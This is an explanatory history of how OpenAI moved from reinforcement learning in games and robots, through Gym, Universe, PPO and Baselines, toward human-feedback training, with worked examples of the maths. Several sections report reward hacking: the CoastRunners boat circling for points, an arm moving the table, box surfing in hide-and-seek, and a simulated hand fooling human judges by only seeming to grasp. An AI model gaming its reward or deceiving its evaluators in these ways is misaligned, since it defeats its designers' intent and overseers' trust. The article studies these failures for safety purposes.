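# How OpenAI moved from reinforcement learning in games and robotics to PPO for human feedback

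## Background: how an agent learns from reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. It acts, receives a number that scores the result, and adjusts itself so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, spent its early years applying the method to video games and simulated robots. By 2022 it was using the method to train language models on the judgments of paid human raters. It used the same algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), in both periods, and some of the later work continued the earlier work. Explaining which parts did requires about half a dozen technical terms, nearly all of which can be illustrated with a game small enough to draw on paper.

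### A robot on a grid

Zemmari's *Basic Concepts in RL* introduces the vocabulary with a grid world, where a robot has to get from a starting square to a goal while avoiding obstacles. Suppose the grid has sixteen squares and one of them is a pit. The robot is the *agent*, the thing that learns. The squares and the rules for moving between them are the *environment*. At each turn the robot takes one of four *actions* (up, down, left, right), and the environment returns a new situation, or *state*, and a *reward*, say +1 for the goal, −1 for the pit and 0 for any other square. An *episode* is one run from the start until the robot reaches the goal or the pit. The *return* is the sum of an episode's rewards, and training aims to maximize the expected return. Designers often reduce the weight of later rewards with a discount factor, γ. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for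 about 37% of its full value.

The *policy* is the rule that picks the actions. Because it determines what the agent does, people often write "policy" where they mean "agent", as OpenAI's *Part 1* (the opening chapter of a free course by the company) notes. The policies discussed here give each action a probability. On a given square, the robot's policy might give 70% to right, 20% to down and 5% to each of the others. A neural network computes those percentages, and training changes the network's adjustable numbers, called parameters. At first the parameters are random and the robot wanders. This is useful because the robot would never try an action that had zero probability.

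### Raising the odds of good actions

Suppose the robot makes nine moves, reaches the goal and collects its +1. It is hard to tell which of the nine moves earned the reward. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) discusses this difficulty, usually called the credit assignment problem. John Schulman was then at the University of California, Berkeley. That December, OpenAI (2015) listed him among its founding members, and listed Sergey Levine and Pieter Abbeel, who co-wrote the paper, among its advisors.

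Part of the solution is a second network. The *value network* predicts, for any state, the return that the agent will collect from there on if it keeps to its present policy. The *advantage* of an action is how much better the action turned out than the value network predicted. If the prediction on some square is 0.4 and the robot goes on to reach the goal, the advantage is 1 − 0.4 = +0.6. If it falls into the pit, the advantage is −1 − 0.4 = −1.4. (The exact definition uses averages. It is the expected return after taking the action, minus the expected return from that state before the agent has chosen.)

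A *policy gradient* method raises the probability of actions with a positive advantage and lowers that of actions with a negative one. The formula is

$$g = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} A_t \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

In this formula, π_θ(a_t | s_t) is the probability that the policy, with parameters θ, gave to the action a_t in the state s_t. Applying ∇_θ log to it gives the direction in which to change the parameters to make that action more likely. A_t is the advantage, which sets the size of the change and reverses it when the action went badly. The sum runs over the steps of an episode, and 𝔼 is the average over many episodes. The program then adds a multiple of g to the parameters, plays some new episodes, and repeats the calculation.

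For example, the robot reaches a fork where it can go left or right. A single parameter θ sets the probability of going right, which is 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), or 50% at θ = 0. The robot goes right, and the advantage is +0.6. The slope of the log-probability of going right is 0.5 at θ = 0, so g = 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. With a multiplier of 1, θ moves to 0.3 and the probability of going right rises to about 57%.

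The advantage gives a less noisy learning signal than the raw return. Suppose a robot gets 10 for going left and 11 for going right. Both numbers are positive, so the raw return pushes up the probability of whichever action the robot happened to try, and this randomness obscures the small difference between the two. Subtracting 10.5 from each makes left negative and right positive, so left becomes less likely and right more likely. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows that subtracting any number that depends only on the state leaves the average gradient unchanged while reducing the noise. According to Schulman and colleagues, weighting by the true advantage gives almost the lowest noise possible.

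The true advantage is unknown, but there is more than one way to estimate it. Suppose the robot steps from a square with a predicted value of 0.4 to one with 0.7, and from there to the goal. One estimate uses the value network's prediction after the first step, which gives 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. It isn't very noisy, but it is wrong whenever the network is wrong. Another uses the actual result, which gives 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. It doesn't rely on the network to predict what follows, but it is affected by luck in every later move. Generalized advantage estimation, the method of Schulman and colleagues, blends the two. It adds up the prediction errors at each step (here 0.3 and then 1 − 0.7 = 0.3), multiplying the second by λ, the third by λ² and so on, where λ is between 0 and 1. Here λ = 0 gives 0.3, λ = 1 gives 0.6 and λ = 0.5 gives 0.45.

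### Why one large step can ruin a policy

The gradient gives a direction for changing the policy's parameters, but not how far to move them. Moving them too far can ruin a policy that was working. *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, another chapter of OpenAI's course, explains that a seemingly small change in the parameters can cause a very large change in performance.

With a multiplier of 20 instead of 1 at the fork, θ jumps from 0 to 6, and the probability of going right jumps from 50% to 99.75%. If the good result was a fluke and left is the better way, the robot will struggle to correct its mistake. It will try left only about once in 400 visits, so its next batch of experience will hold almost no evidence for left. Bad results on the right will also do little to correct θ, because the slope of the log-probability has fallen to about one two-hundredth of what it was.

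A network that learns from a fixed set of correct answers can often recover from a bad update, because the update doesn't change the training data. An agent's training data comes from acting on its policy, so a bad update can affect the data too. According to the teaching site Daily Dose of Data Science, a damaged policy gathers poor experience, and the next gradient, computed from that experience, can damage the policy further.

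Tiny policy updates would be safe but slow, because experience becomes less useful as the policy changes and the agent has to keep playing new episodes. OpenAI's *Proximal Policy Optimization* describes the practical problem as taking the biggest improvement step that the available data allow without causing performance to collapse. Trust region policy optimization (TRPO), from 2015, and PPO, from 2017, are two methods for addressing this problem.

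### A language model as a policy

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next *token*, which is a word or a piece of one. This makes it a policy in the sense above, and *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) defines it as one. The prompt is the opening situation, each token is an action, and the finished text completes the episode. GPT-2, the OpenAI model in that paper, had 50,257 possible actions, compared with the robot's four.

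OpenAI's papers describe the episode in two ways. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) treats every token as a time step. The episode ends when the model produces its end-of-text token, and the reward model gives its only score at that point, for the whole summary. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a "bandit environment", a term that comes from slot machines, in which the model receives one prompt, gives one response and gets one reward before the episode ends. The two descriptions are compatible because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Its logarithm is therefore a sum over tokens, so applying one advantage to the whole text is the same as applying that advantage to each token. Treating each token as a time step also allows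 a different advantage for each token, which a value network provides.

Games, robotics and language models share this vocabulary but differ in many other ways. The grid has its own rules, and a robot hand is subject to friction and gravity. In the usual training of a language model, the environment does little more than append the chosen token, and the response doesn't affect which prompt comes next. The starting point differs even more. A robot with a random policy will eventually reach the goal by chance, but picking a few dozen tokens at random from 50,257 will never in practice produce a decent summary. Reinforcement learning on text therefore starts from a model that has already learned to write by predicting vast amounts of human text, a stage known as pretraining. Lambert concludes that the method is inspired by reinforcement learning but "very distinct" from the traditional kind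 in implementation.

### Where the reward comes from

None of this machinery depends on who or what produces the reward. For the results it matters a great deal.

In a video game, the researcher can use the score that the game's makers wrote for players. Elsewhere, an engineer writes a formula to get a particular behaviour out of a machine. In Lambert's example, a thermostat earns +1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. For text, ROUGE, a standard measure for summaries, counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with one written by a person. But the engineer may write the wrong formula. Stiennon and colleagues point to several studies in which ROUGE tracked human judgments of quality poorly.

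For many tasks, such as giving a helpful answer or a vivid description, nobody can write a usable formula for the reward. People can still compare two or more attempts and pick the best. A *reward model* is a network trained on such comparisons to predict a score, which then serves as the reward. The whole procedure, from collecting comparisons to training a policy against the reward model, is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

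Unlike a game's score, a reward model's score is an estimate, and it is reliable only for text that resembles what the raters compared. Training pushes a policy towards whatever scores well, which may lead it to produce text so unlike the text in their comparisons that the scores are meaningless. So OpenAI's researchers needed a way to measure how much training had changed a policy.

### KL divergence

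The measure they used is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, between two sets of probabilities P and Q:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

Suppose a prompt ends "The film was" and only two tokens can follow, "good" and "bad". The original model, Q, gives each a probability of 50%. After some training, the policy, P, gives "good" 80% and "bad" 20%. The divergence is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5), which is 0.376 − 0.183, or about 0.19. The unit is the nat because the logarithms are natural. The divergence would be zero if the policy had not changed, and it can never be negative. Swapping P and Q gives a different answer, about 0.22, so the divergence isn't quite a distance.

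The divergence rises sharply when the policy often chooses words that the original model rarely chose. If the original model gave "good" 99.9% and "bad" 0.1%, and the policy now gives each 50%, the divergence is about 2.76, some fourteen times the earlier figure of 0.19. The divergence also adds up over a text, so forty tokens that each contribute 0.19 total 7.6.

KL divergence is used in two ways. TRPO uses it to limit how much each update changes the policy. RLHF on language models uses it to compare the policy with a *reference model*, a fixed copy of the language model from which training began, and subtracts from the reward a *KL penalty* that grows as the two move apart. Limiting each update doesn't replace the penalty, because many small updates can still add up to a large change from the original model.

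### Dates, 2015 to 2022

- **December 2015:** OpenAI's founders announce it as a non-profit research company.
- **2017:** OpenAI publishes PPO and Baselines, a public library of reinforcement learning code. In November it adds PPO2, a version of PPO for graphics processors.
- **2017:** Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind train agents in Atari games and simulated robots from human comparisons.
- **2017 to 2019:** OpenAI uses PPO at large scale for OpenAI Five, which plays the video game Dota 2, and Dactyl, a robot hand.
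- **September 2019:** OpenAI researchers fine-tune GPT-2 on human comparisons, using PPO2.
- **September 2020:** A second OpenAI paper applies the method to summarization, with larger models.
- **October 2020:** OpenAI winds down its robotics team.
- **July 2021:** The public learns that the robotics team is gone.
- **March 2022:** OpenAI publishes the InstructGPT paper, on models trained to follow instructions.
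- **November 2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT. In the launch post, OpenAI (2022) names RLHF and PPO as part of its training.

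## OpenAI's first agents and the rewards they exploited (2015 to 2016)

On 20 June 2016, six months after OpenAI was founded, four of its founders, Ilya Sutskever, Greg Brockman, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, published a list of technical goals (OpenAI, 2016). They wrote that OpenAI would train a single agent to play a wide variety of games and try to get an off-the-shelf robot to do basic housework. It would also try to build an agent that could carry out a complex task described in ordinary language, and ask for clarification if the description was ambiguous. To track progress, OpenAI would assemble a shared set of games, robotics problems and language problems, and measure how well one agent could achieve "its user's intended goal" across all of them.

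So language was among OpenAI's goals almost from the beginning. But in 2016 the four saw no promising algorithm for holding a conversation, fully understanding a document or following complex instructions. Reinforcement learning was further along in games and robotics. The four called robotics a good testbed for many AI challenges, and they described games as "virtual mini-worlds" so diverse that mastering them would require much better learning algorithms. They also expected progress on one project to help the others, because the projects had "shared cores".

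### Gym and Universe

Two months earlier, OpenAI had released Gym, a free collection of practice tasks for reinforcement learning. In its announcement, OpenAI argued that large labelled datasets such as ImageNet had driven progress in other kinds of machine learning, and that reinforcement learning lacked a good equivalent. Existing collections had too little variety and were often hard to set up. Research groups also used slightly different versions of the same task, with different rewards or actions, which made their results hard to compare.

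*OpenAI Gym* (Brockman, Cheung, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) described one interface for every task. The researcher's program calls the function `reset` to begin an episode and receive a first observation. It then calls `step` with an action, and the environment returns a new observation, a reward and a flag that shows whether the episode is over. Whoever writes a task also writes its reward. Because the interface was the same, a researcher could try one learning algorithm on Atari games, a small Go board and a simulated robot with few changes. If OpenAI altered a task, it would also raise the version number, for example from CartPole-v0 to CartPole-v1, so that nobody would compare scores from two different problems.

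Universe, which OpenAI released on 5 December 2016, extended the interface to ordinary software. OpenAI's *Universe* (2016) explains that an agent looked at the pixels on a screen and operated a virtual keyboard and mouse, so it could in principle use any program a person could, without access to the code. The release included 1,000 Flash games (small games that ran in a web browser), along with Atari games and practice tasks on web pages. A sample agent learned to play a sped-up version of the tennis game Pong in an hour and won by 17 points, while people playing at that speed lost by 11.

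Researchers could read an Atari game's score directly from its memory, but every Flash game stored its score differently. OpenAI therefore trained a neural network to read the score from the screen, and passed that number to the agent as its reward. At launch, only 100 of the 1,000 Flash games had rewards. People could still record themselves playing the rest, and OpenAI found such recordings extremely useful. It would first train an agent to imitate the recorded play, then switch to reinforcement learning. InstructGPT's training followed the same order in 2022, though the resemblance alone doesn't show that one came from the other.

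Simulation suited the learning methods of the time because they needed enormous amounts of practice. OpenAI described agents that start from nothing and "twitch randomly through tens of millions of trials". A physical robot would take years to do that and would probably break first, whereas a researcher can run dozens of copies of a game at once. Jack Clark, a policy researcher then at OpenAI, wrote in his newsletter *Import AI* (Clark, 2016) that the effort behind Universe suggested to him that the new competition in AI was over environments and computation rather than static datasets. He was right about computation, but datasets mattered more over the next several years than he expected, because GPT-2 and its successors got most of their knowledge from a fixed body of text.

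### CoastRunners

CoastRunners is a boat-racing game in which most players try to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI's researchers assumed that the score would still reflect how well a player raced, and they included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

Clark and his colleague Dario Amodei described what happened in *Faulty reward functions in the wild*, which OpenAI published on 21 December 2016. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and hit the same three targets over and over, timing its laps to arrive just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but on average it scored 20% more than human players. This is a *reward exploit*, meaning behaviour that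 scores highly on the reward without doing what the agent's designers wanted.

An invented example, with numbers that give the same 20% gap, shows why circling was the better strategy. Each target is worth 10 points, crossing the finish line is worth nothing, a crash matters only if the boat loses time, and the game stops after 100 seconds. A boat that races properly hits 30 targets and finishes just as time runs out, scoring 300 points, or 3 points a second. A boat that heads for the lagoon takes 20 seconds to get there and hits 6 targets on the way, for 60 points. Each lap of the lagoon then takes 8 seconds and earns 30 points, or 3.75 points a second. In the remaining 80 seconds the boat completes ten laps, which add 300 points and bring its total to 360.

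Now suppose the boat has so far learned only to race. At the mouth of the lagoon, with 80 seconds left, its value network predicts 240 more points. By chance, the boat makes one lap of the lagoon before carrying on. It gets 30 points for the lap and 216 for the remaining 72 seconds of racing, or 246 in total. The advantage is +6, so a policy gradient method makes the turn into the lagoon slightly more likely. Two laps would give 252, three would give 258 and ten would give 300. Training can therefore move the boat from racing to circling one lap at a time, because each lap scores 6 points more than eight seconds of racing. Once the boat always circles, the value network predicts 300 at the mouth of the lagoon, so carrying on along the course has an advantage of −60.

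Clark and Amodei listed three directions that OpenAI was exploring to prevent such cases, besides writing rewards more carefully. An agent could learn by imitating people, nearly all of whom would try to finish the race. People could judge the agent's episodes, either as well as demonstrating the task or instead of demonstrating it. Or an agent could train on many similar games and infer that racing games are usually about finishing. They warned that the third approach could also fail. An agent trained on many games with a small penalty for driving off the road might treat doing so as minor even where the stakes are much higher. And if a neural network inferred the reward, it might give very high scores to situations that correspond to no sensible goal.

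The second direction led to RLHF. A person who watched one clip of the boat circling in flames and another of it racing could easily have chosen between them. Clark and Amodei thought a very small amount of such feedback might have stopped the circling, but they didn't report an experiment testing this.

### *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

In June 2016, before the boat got stuck in its lagoon, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) discussed using human judgments as a reward. Amodei was then at Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, and by December he was working on Universe at OpenAI. Schulman was the only author listed at OpenAI. Another author, Paul Christiano, was listed at Berkeley, but he and Brockman wrote OpenAI's announcement of the paper, *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016), and he later became first author of the 2017 paper on learning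 from comparisons.

The paper was meant to change how people discussed accidents with AI. Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, complained that most earlier discussion had been very hypothetical and speculative. He and his co-authors wanted problems that researchers could study with existing systems. They described five, including reward hacking, their name for pursuing reward exploits.

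"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses a fictional office-cleaning robot as its running example. If the robot earns its reward for seeing no mess, it can close its eyes. This happens because an agent has only an imperfect view of what its designer cares about. If the designer notices that a robot uses more bleach when it cleans more, and rewards it for using bleach, the robot can pour bleach down the drain. A measure that ordinarily tracks success stops tracking it once somebody makes it the target, which economists call Goodhart's law. An advertising program can also create a feedback loop by showing popular adverts in larger type, which makes them more popular still.

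The other three causes become more serious as agents become more capable. A complicated system has more bugs for an agent to find. Computing a reward based on an abstract idea may require a neural network, which may give absurdly high scores to unusual inputs. Some physical device also has to compute the reward, so an agent with enough control over its surroundings could tamper with that device.

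CoastRunners is a case of Goodhart's law. The game's makers designed the targets to reappear, so the boat exploited no bug. A person trying to win the race collects points along the way, so their score is a fair measure of racing. The measure failed when an algorithm searched only for points. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) cites later experiments in which reward hacking grew as training optimized harder against an imperfect reward.

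Amodei and colleagues suggested ten partial remedies, some of which can be tried on the invented boat race. One was to cap the reward. With a cap of 300 points, a circling boat reaches the maximum after 84 seconds and a racing boat after 100. The cap removes the extra points for circling but gives the boat no incentive to race. Another was to combine several rewards, for example by taking the lowest. If the second reward measured distance along the course, circling would score badly, though they warned that a single trick might score well on all the rewards at once. They also suggested training a fixed reward function in advance, so that the agent couldn't influence it, but such a function can't learn from what the agent does later.

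The passage in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* closest to RLHF concerns a separate problem, scalable oversight. Suppose a robot's true goal is for the user to be happy with its work after inspecting it for several hours. Nobody can spend that long inspecting the work after every training episode. The paper proposed training a model to predict the true score, using the few episodes that have one, and relying on its predictions for the rest. It described this as feasible partly because many reinforcement learning methods already trained a very similar model, such as a value network. As a first test, it suggested Atari games in which the agent sees its real score only a small number of times.

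CoastRunners gave OpenAI a vivid example, from its own software, of a problem that Amodei, Christiano and Schulman had already described with an imaginary robot. OpenAI's idea of learning a reward from people did not come from the game.

### Later exploits in simulation

Two other well-known exploits in OpenAI's simulators date from 2018 and 2019, after OpenAI had published its first paper on learning rewards from people. They confirmed OpenAI's motive for adopting that method but did not prompt the decision.

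In the earlier case, a simulated arm that was supposed to push a block to a target position on a table learned to move the table instead, according to *Specification Gaming Examples*, a public list of reward exploits. The task was one of a set that OpenAI released for Gym in February 2018, which *Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes. OpenAI's *Ingredients for robotics research* gives the default reward as −1 until the agent reaches the goal and 0 once it has. In the Farama Foundation's documentation for a later version of the task, the block has arrived when it is within five centimetres of the target. Moving the table worked because it also moved the block, and the reward depends only on where the block ends up. The list traces the case to a report that Chopra posted on Gym's public issue tracker in 2018, not to an OpenAI paper.

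OpenAI's own researchers reported the other case in September 2019. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) used PPO to train teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated arena with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders received +1 when all of them were out of sight and −1 when a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers received the opposite. According to the accompanying blog post, *Emergent tool use*, the training infrastructure and algorithms were those used for OpenAI Five and Dactyl.

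After about 25 million episodes, the hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to use ramps to climb in, and 10 million episodes later the hiders learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there. The researchers expected the contest to end at that point, but after 380 million episodes in total, the seekers learned to climb a locked ramp, step onto a box and ride it to the shelter, which the researchers called box surfing. This worked because the simulator let an agent push itself along even when it wasn't touching the ground, and a box it was holding moved with it.

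*Specification Gaming Examples* quotes OpenAI's descriptions of other tricks. Hiders exploited the contact physics to remove ramps from the arena, and seekers launched themselves upward by running a ramp into a wall at the right angle. In rare cases, hiders picked up a box and ran away with it endlessly.

Box surfing is weaker evidence than CoastRunners that rewards should be learned from people. The surfing seekers did find the hiders, which is what the reward was for. The mistake was in the simulated physics, and a person judging the episode might well have rated the seekers highly for ingenuity. Baker and colleagues counted box surfing among the six stages of strategy that the agents developed, but they also gave it as an example of the "unwanted behaviors" that better environments should prevent, citing *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

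### Whether a better score would have been enough

A sceptic could say that CoastRunners shows only that OpenAI chose a bad score to reward, and that the researchers should have rewarded the boat for finishing the race.

This is basically right for CoastRunners, although the obvious fix, a bonus for finishing, can fail. In the invented 100-second race, finishing is worth more than circling once the bonus exceeds 60 points. But suppose the game lasts seven minutes, ends when the boat finishes, and has a bonus of 500 points. A boat that goes straight to the finish scores 800, and one that circles until time runs out scores 1,560. The best strategy is to circle the lagoon forty times and then finish just before time runs out, which scores 2,000. Raising the bonus doesn't help, because a boat that circles first also collects it.

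A better fix is to reward every metre of progress along the course and deduct the same amount for every metre backwards, so that a full circle earns nothing. Without the deduction, an agent could still earn reward by going in circles. *Specification Gaming Examples* includes a 1998 case in which an agent on a simulated bicycle was rewarded for moving towards a goal but not penalized for moving away, and it learned to ride in circles around the goal.

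Other exploits can be patched too. Baker and colleagues stopped hiders from running away by deducting 10 points from any agent that went too far outside the arena. Fixing the table to the floor would stop the arm from moving it. In each case, someone can identify the exploit, express the fix as a rule, and change the reward or the simulator.

Amodei and colleagues argued that the mistakes behind reward exploits have general causes and that it makes sense to work on those causes, anticipating the objection that the exploits are just separate mistakes by individual designers. Mistakes by expert designers support their view. DeepMind (2020) described a robot arm whose task was to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The designers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, which seems like a sensible measure of whether the block is on top of another, but the arm raised that face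 by turning the block upside down.

A designer who patches a reward also has to specify what the patch forbids. Amodei and colleagues imagined a robot that knocks over a vase while carrying a box across a room. The designer can add a penalty for breaking vases, but the robot could also short out a socket or damage a wall, and it may not be feasible to list every kind of damage in advance.

Learning the reward from people avoids the need for a complete list, but it doesn't eliminate exploits. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) concludes that human feedback helps avoid the most obvious errors but can still produce reward hacking, even in simple environments. In OpenAI's 2017 experiments, for example, a simulated hand fooled its human judges by only appearing to grasp an object. If a good formula is available, as it was for the boat race, writing it down takes less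 work than asking people and is probably safer.

The case for human feedback is much stronger where no good formula for the reward exists, as with the simulated backflip that OpenAI and DeepMind trained in 2017. Much of what OpenAI wanted to build in June 2016 also lacked a built-in score like a video game's. A household robot has to tidy a room the way its owner would like, and an agent that follows complex instructions has to do what the user meant.

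## PPO and the Baselines code (2017)

A reward is useful only if an algorithm can learn from it reliably, whether game makers or human judges provide it. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) begins with the drawbacks of the leading algorithms. Q-learning, which estimates the value of each available action and usually picks the highest, did well on Atari games but failed on many simple problems. Plain policy gradient methods used data inefficiently and needed a lot of tuning, while TRPO was dependable but complicated.

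A plain policy gradient method is inefficient because it plays a batch of episodes, makes one update and discards the batch. OpenAI wrote in its release post for PPO that such methods often took millions or billions of timesteps to learn simple tasks. Making several updates from each batch would use the data more fully, but Schulman and colleagues found that this often ruined the policy by changing it too much.

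### TRPO and its limits

TRPO and PPO both reweight data from the old policy to estimate how well a new policy would perform. Suppose a robot at a fork goes left and right equally often. Going right has an advantage of +0.6, and going left has an advantage of −0.6. If a new policy would go right 60% of the time, each recorded right turn gets a weight of 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and each left turn gets a weight of 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. The estimated gain is 0.5 × 1.2 × 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.12. This weighted average is called the *surrogate objective* because it stands in for the result of running the new policy.

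But the surrogate keeps rising, up to 0.6 for a robot that always goes right, even if the robot was only lucky in a small batch. It is also calculated as if the new policy will visit the same squares as the old one, which is roughly true only while the two are similar.

Schulman, Levine and colleagues, who introduced TRPO in 2015, proved that a policy can't get worse if each update maximizes the surrogate minus a large enough multiple of the KL divergence between the old and new policies. (The proof assumes exact advantages.) But the multiple in their proof is 4γ/(1 − γ)² times the largest advantage. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, that is 39,600 times the largest advantage, and a penalty of that size permits only minute steps. They also found it hard to pick a smaller multiple that worked across problems. So they replaced the penalty with a fixed limit, δ, on the average divergence:

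$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}A_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{old}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)\right] \le \delta$$

In their experiments with simulated robots, δ was 0.01. At the fork, that limit would let the probability of going right rise from 50% to about 57% in one update.

For each update, TRPO approximates the surrogate with a linear function and the divergence with a quadratic one. The conjugate gradient method then finds a good direction, and the program tries shorter and shorter steps in that direction until one satisfies the limit. According to Schulman, Levine and colleagues, this takes only slightly more computation than finding the gradient.

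A more serious limitation was that TRPO didn't suit some kinds of network. In an agent that plays Atari games, the policy and the value network often share the layers that process the image, since both use information such as the position of the ball. Training the value network changes those layers, and so changes the policy in a way TRPO's limit doesn't control. TRPO is also incompatible with dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training.

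Simulated robots had learned to swim, hop and walk using TRPO. On the Atari game Breakout, its better variant scored 34.2, compared with 168 for Q-learning, though the researchers ran each game only once and used a small network.

### The clipped objective

PPO keeps the surrogate but replaces the constraint with a formula that ordinary gradient methods can handle:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\min\big(r_t(\theta)\,A_t,\;\; \mathrm{clip}(r_t(\theta),\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big)\right]$$

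Here r_t(θ) is the probability that the new policy gives the recorded action, divided by the probability that the old policy gave it. (The letter r stands for ratio, not reward.) A_t is the estimated advantage of the action at time t, and 𝔼 is the average over the batch. The clip function replaces any ratio below 1 − ε with 1 − ε and any ratio above 1 + ε with 1 + ε. The researcher chooses ε, usually 0.1 or 0.2. The min function takes the smaller of the two products, and training adjusts the policy's parameters, θ, to maximize L.

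Suppose ε is 0.2 and an action has become 30% more likely, so r = 1.3. If the advantage is +2, the unclipped product is 1.3 × 2 = 2.6 and the clipped product is 1.2 × 2 = 2.4. PPO uses the smaller value, 2.4, which stays the same if the action becomes even more likely. The gradient for this action is therefore zero, so training stops pushing up its probability.

If the advantage is −2, the unclipped product is −2.6 and the clipped one is −2.4. The minimum is the unclipped product, so the gradient remains and makes the action less likely. An action with a bad result can become more likely by accident because one network sets the probabilities in every state, and an update that helps in one state can do harm in another. If PPO clipped here too, it couldn't correct this. The same logic applies when an action has become less likely. At r = 0.7, the gradient stops if the advantage is negative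 and remains if it is positive.

At the fork, a first update with a multiplier of 1 raises the probability of going right from 50% to 57%, a ratio of 1.15. A second update from the same batch raises it to 64%, a ratio of 1.29 to the original probability. The ratios for both turns are now outside the clipping range, so a third update changes nothing.

Clipping doesn't guarantee small steps. Every ratio is 1 before the first update, so clipping doesn't limit that update. With a multiplier of 20, it raises the probability to 99.75%. The gradient is then zero, so further updates from that batch don't bring the probability back down. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) measured the ratios while PPO trained a simulated humanoid and found that the largest consistently exceeded 1 + ε. PPO therefore still depends on a sensible step size.

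The PPO paper also describes a variant that subtracts β times the KL divergence from the surrogate. Unlike the KL penalty in RLHF, this penalty compares the policy with the version just before the update. If the divergence after an update is more than 1.5 times a chosen target, β doubles for the next update, and if it is less than two-thirds of the target, β halves. This variant came first, and Heess, TB and colleagues (2017), in *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments*, used it at DeepMind to train simulated bodies to run, jump and crouch through obstacle courses.

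In each cycle of PPO, several copies of the agent play for a fixed number of steps, and the program estimates the advantages, usually by generalized advantage estimation. It then goes through the batch several times in small random portions, updating the policy after each one. In the main robotics tests, the program went through each batch of 2,048 steps ten times in portions of 64, making 320 updates where a plain policy gradient method would make one.

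When the policy and value network share layers, PPO trains them together on a single objective, which avoids TRPO's difficulty with shared networks. The objective is L minus the value network's squared prediction error, plus a small bonus for randomness in the policy to keep the agent exploring.

### Tests on simulated robots and Atari games

Schulman and colleagues first compared versions of the objective on seven simulated robotics tasks from Gym, with three runs of a million timesteps on each. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1.

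| Objective | Average score |
|---|---|
| No clipping or penalty | −0.39 |
| Clipping, ε = 0.1 | 0.76 |
| Clipping, ε = 0.2 | 0.82 |
| Clipping, ε = 0.3 | 0.70 |
| Adaptive KL penalty, best setting | 0.74 |
| Fixed KL penalty, best setting | 0.72 |

The negative score comes from one task, making a robot called HalfCheetah run, on which the agent ended up much worse than random. Clipping's lead over the penalties is fairly small, given that there were 21 runs. Clipped PPO also beat TRPO and several other algorithms on almost all seven tasks.

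The Atari results were more mixed. The researchers compared PPO on 49 games with A2C, a plain policy gradient method, and ACER, a method from DeepMind. Each algorithm played 40 million frames of each game. ACER, described in *Sample Efficient Actor-Critic with Experience Replay* (2016), stores past experience and learns from it again, correcting for the fact that an older policy produced it.

| Measure | A2C | ACER | PPO | Tie |
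|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games won on average score over all of training | 1 | 18 | 30 | 0 |
| Games won on score in the last 100 episodes | 1 | 28 | 19 | 1 |

PPO generally learned faster, but ACER more often finished ahead. OpenAI described ACER as only marginally better than PPO on Atari and far more complicated. ACER was far more complicated, but "marginally" understates its lead. On Breakout, ACER scored 456.4, A2C 303.0 and PPO 274.8, and on Gopher ACER scored about thirteen times as much as PPO. PPO also won some games by a wide margin, scoring 9,928.7 on Kangaroo against ACER's 50.0. The results make a good case for PPO as a simple method that works on both robots and games, but they don't show that it was the best method for games.

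### Baselines, PPO1 and PPO2

OpenAI had already released the first part of Baselines, its collection of reinforcement learning code, on 24 May 2017. OpenAI (2017) described Baselines as an internal effort to reproduce published algorithms and match their results. The first part contained DQN, which is DeepMind's version of Q-learning with neural networks, and three DQN variants.

OpenAI's announcement justified this work by citing bugs in existing code. In a sample of ten popular reimplementations of reinforcement learning algorithms, six had subtle bugs that the programmers later confirmed. Such bugs are easy to miss because the program often still runs and learns something. OpenAI's own DQN agent did badly at Seaquest, a submarine game, because the researchers had miscalibrated the conversion of the screen to greyscale, which made the fish invisible to the agent.

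The history of the PPO code is well documented, because Baselines is public and records every change. ICLR Blog Track's *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* traces the main events:

- **20 July 2017:** OpenAI adds its first PPO code.
- **16 November 2017:** The maintainers add a rewritten version, PPO2, and rename the old one PPO1.
- **10 August 2018:** They publish PPO2's scores on simulated robotics tasks.
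- **4 October 2018:** They publish its scores on Atari games.
- **31 January 2020:** They make the last change to the library.

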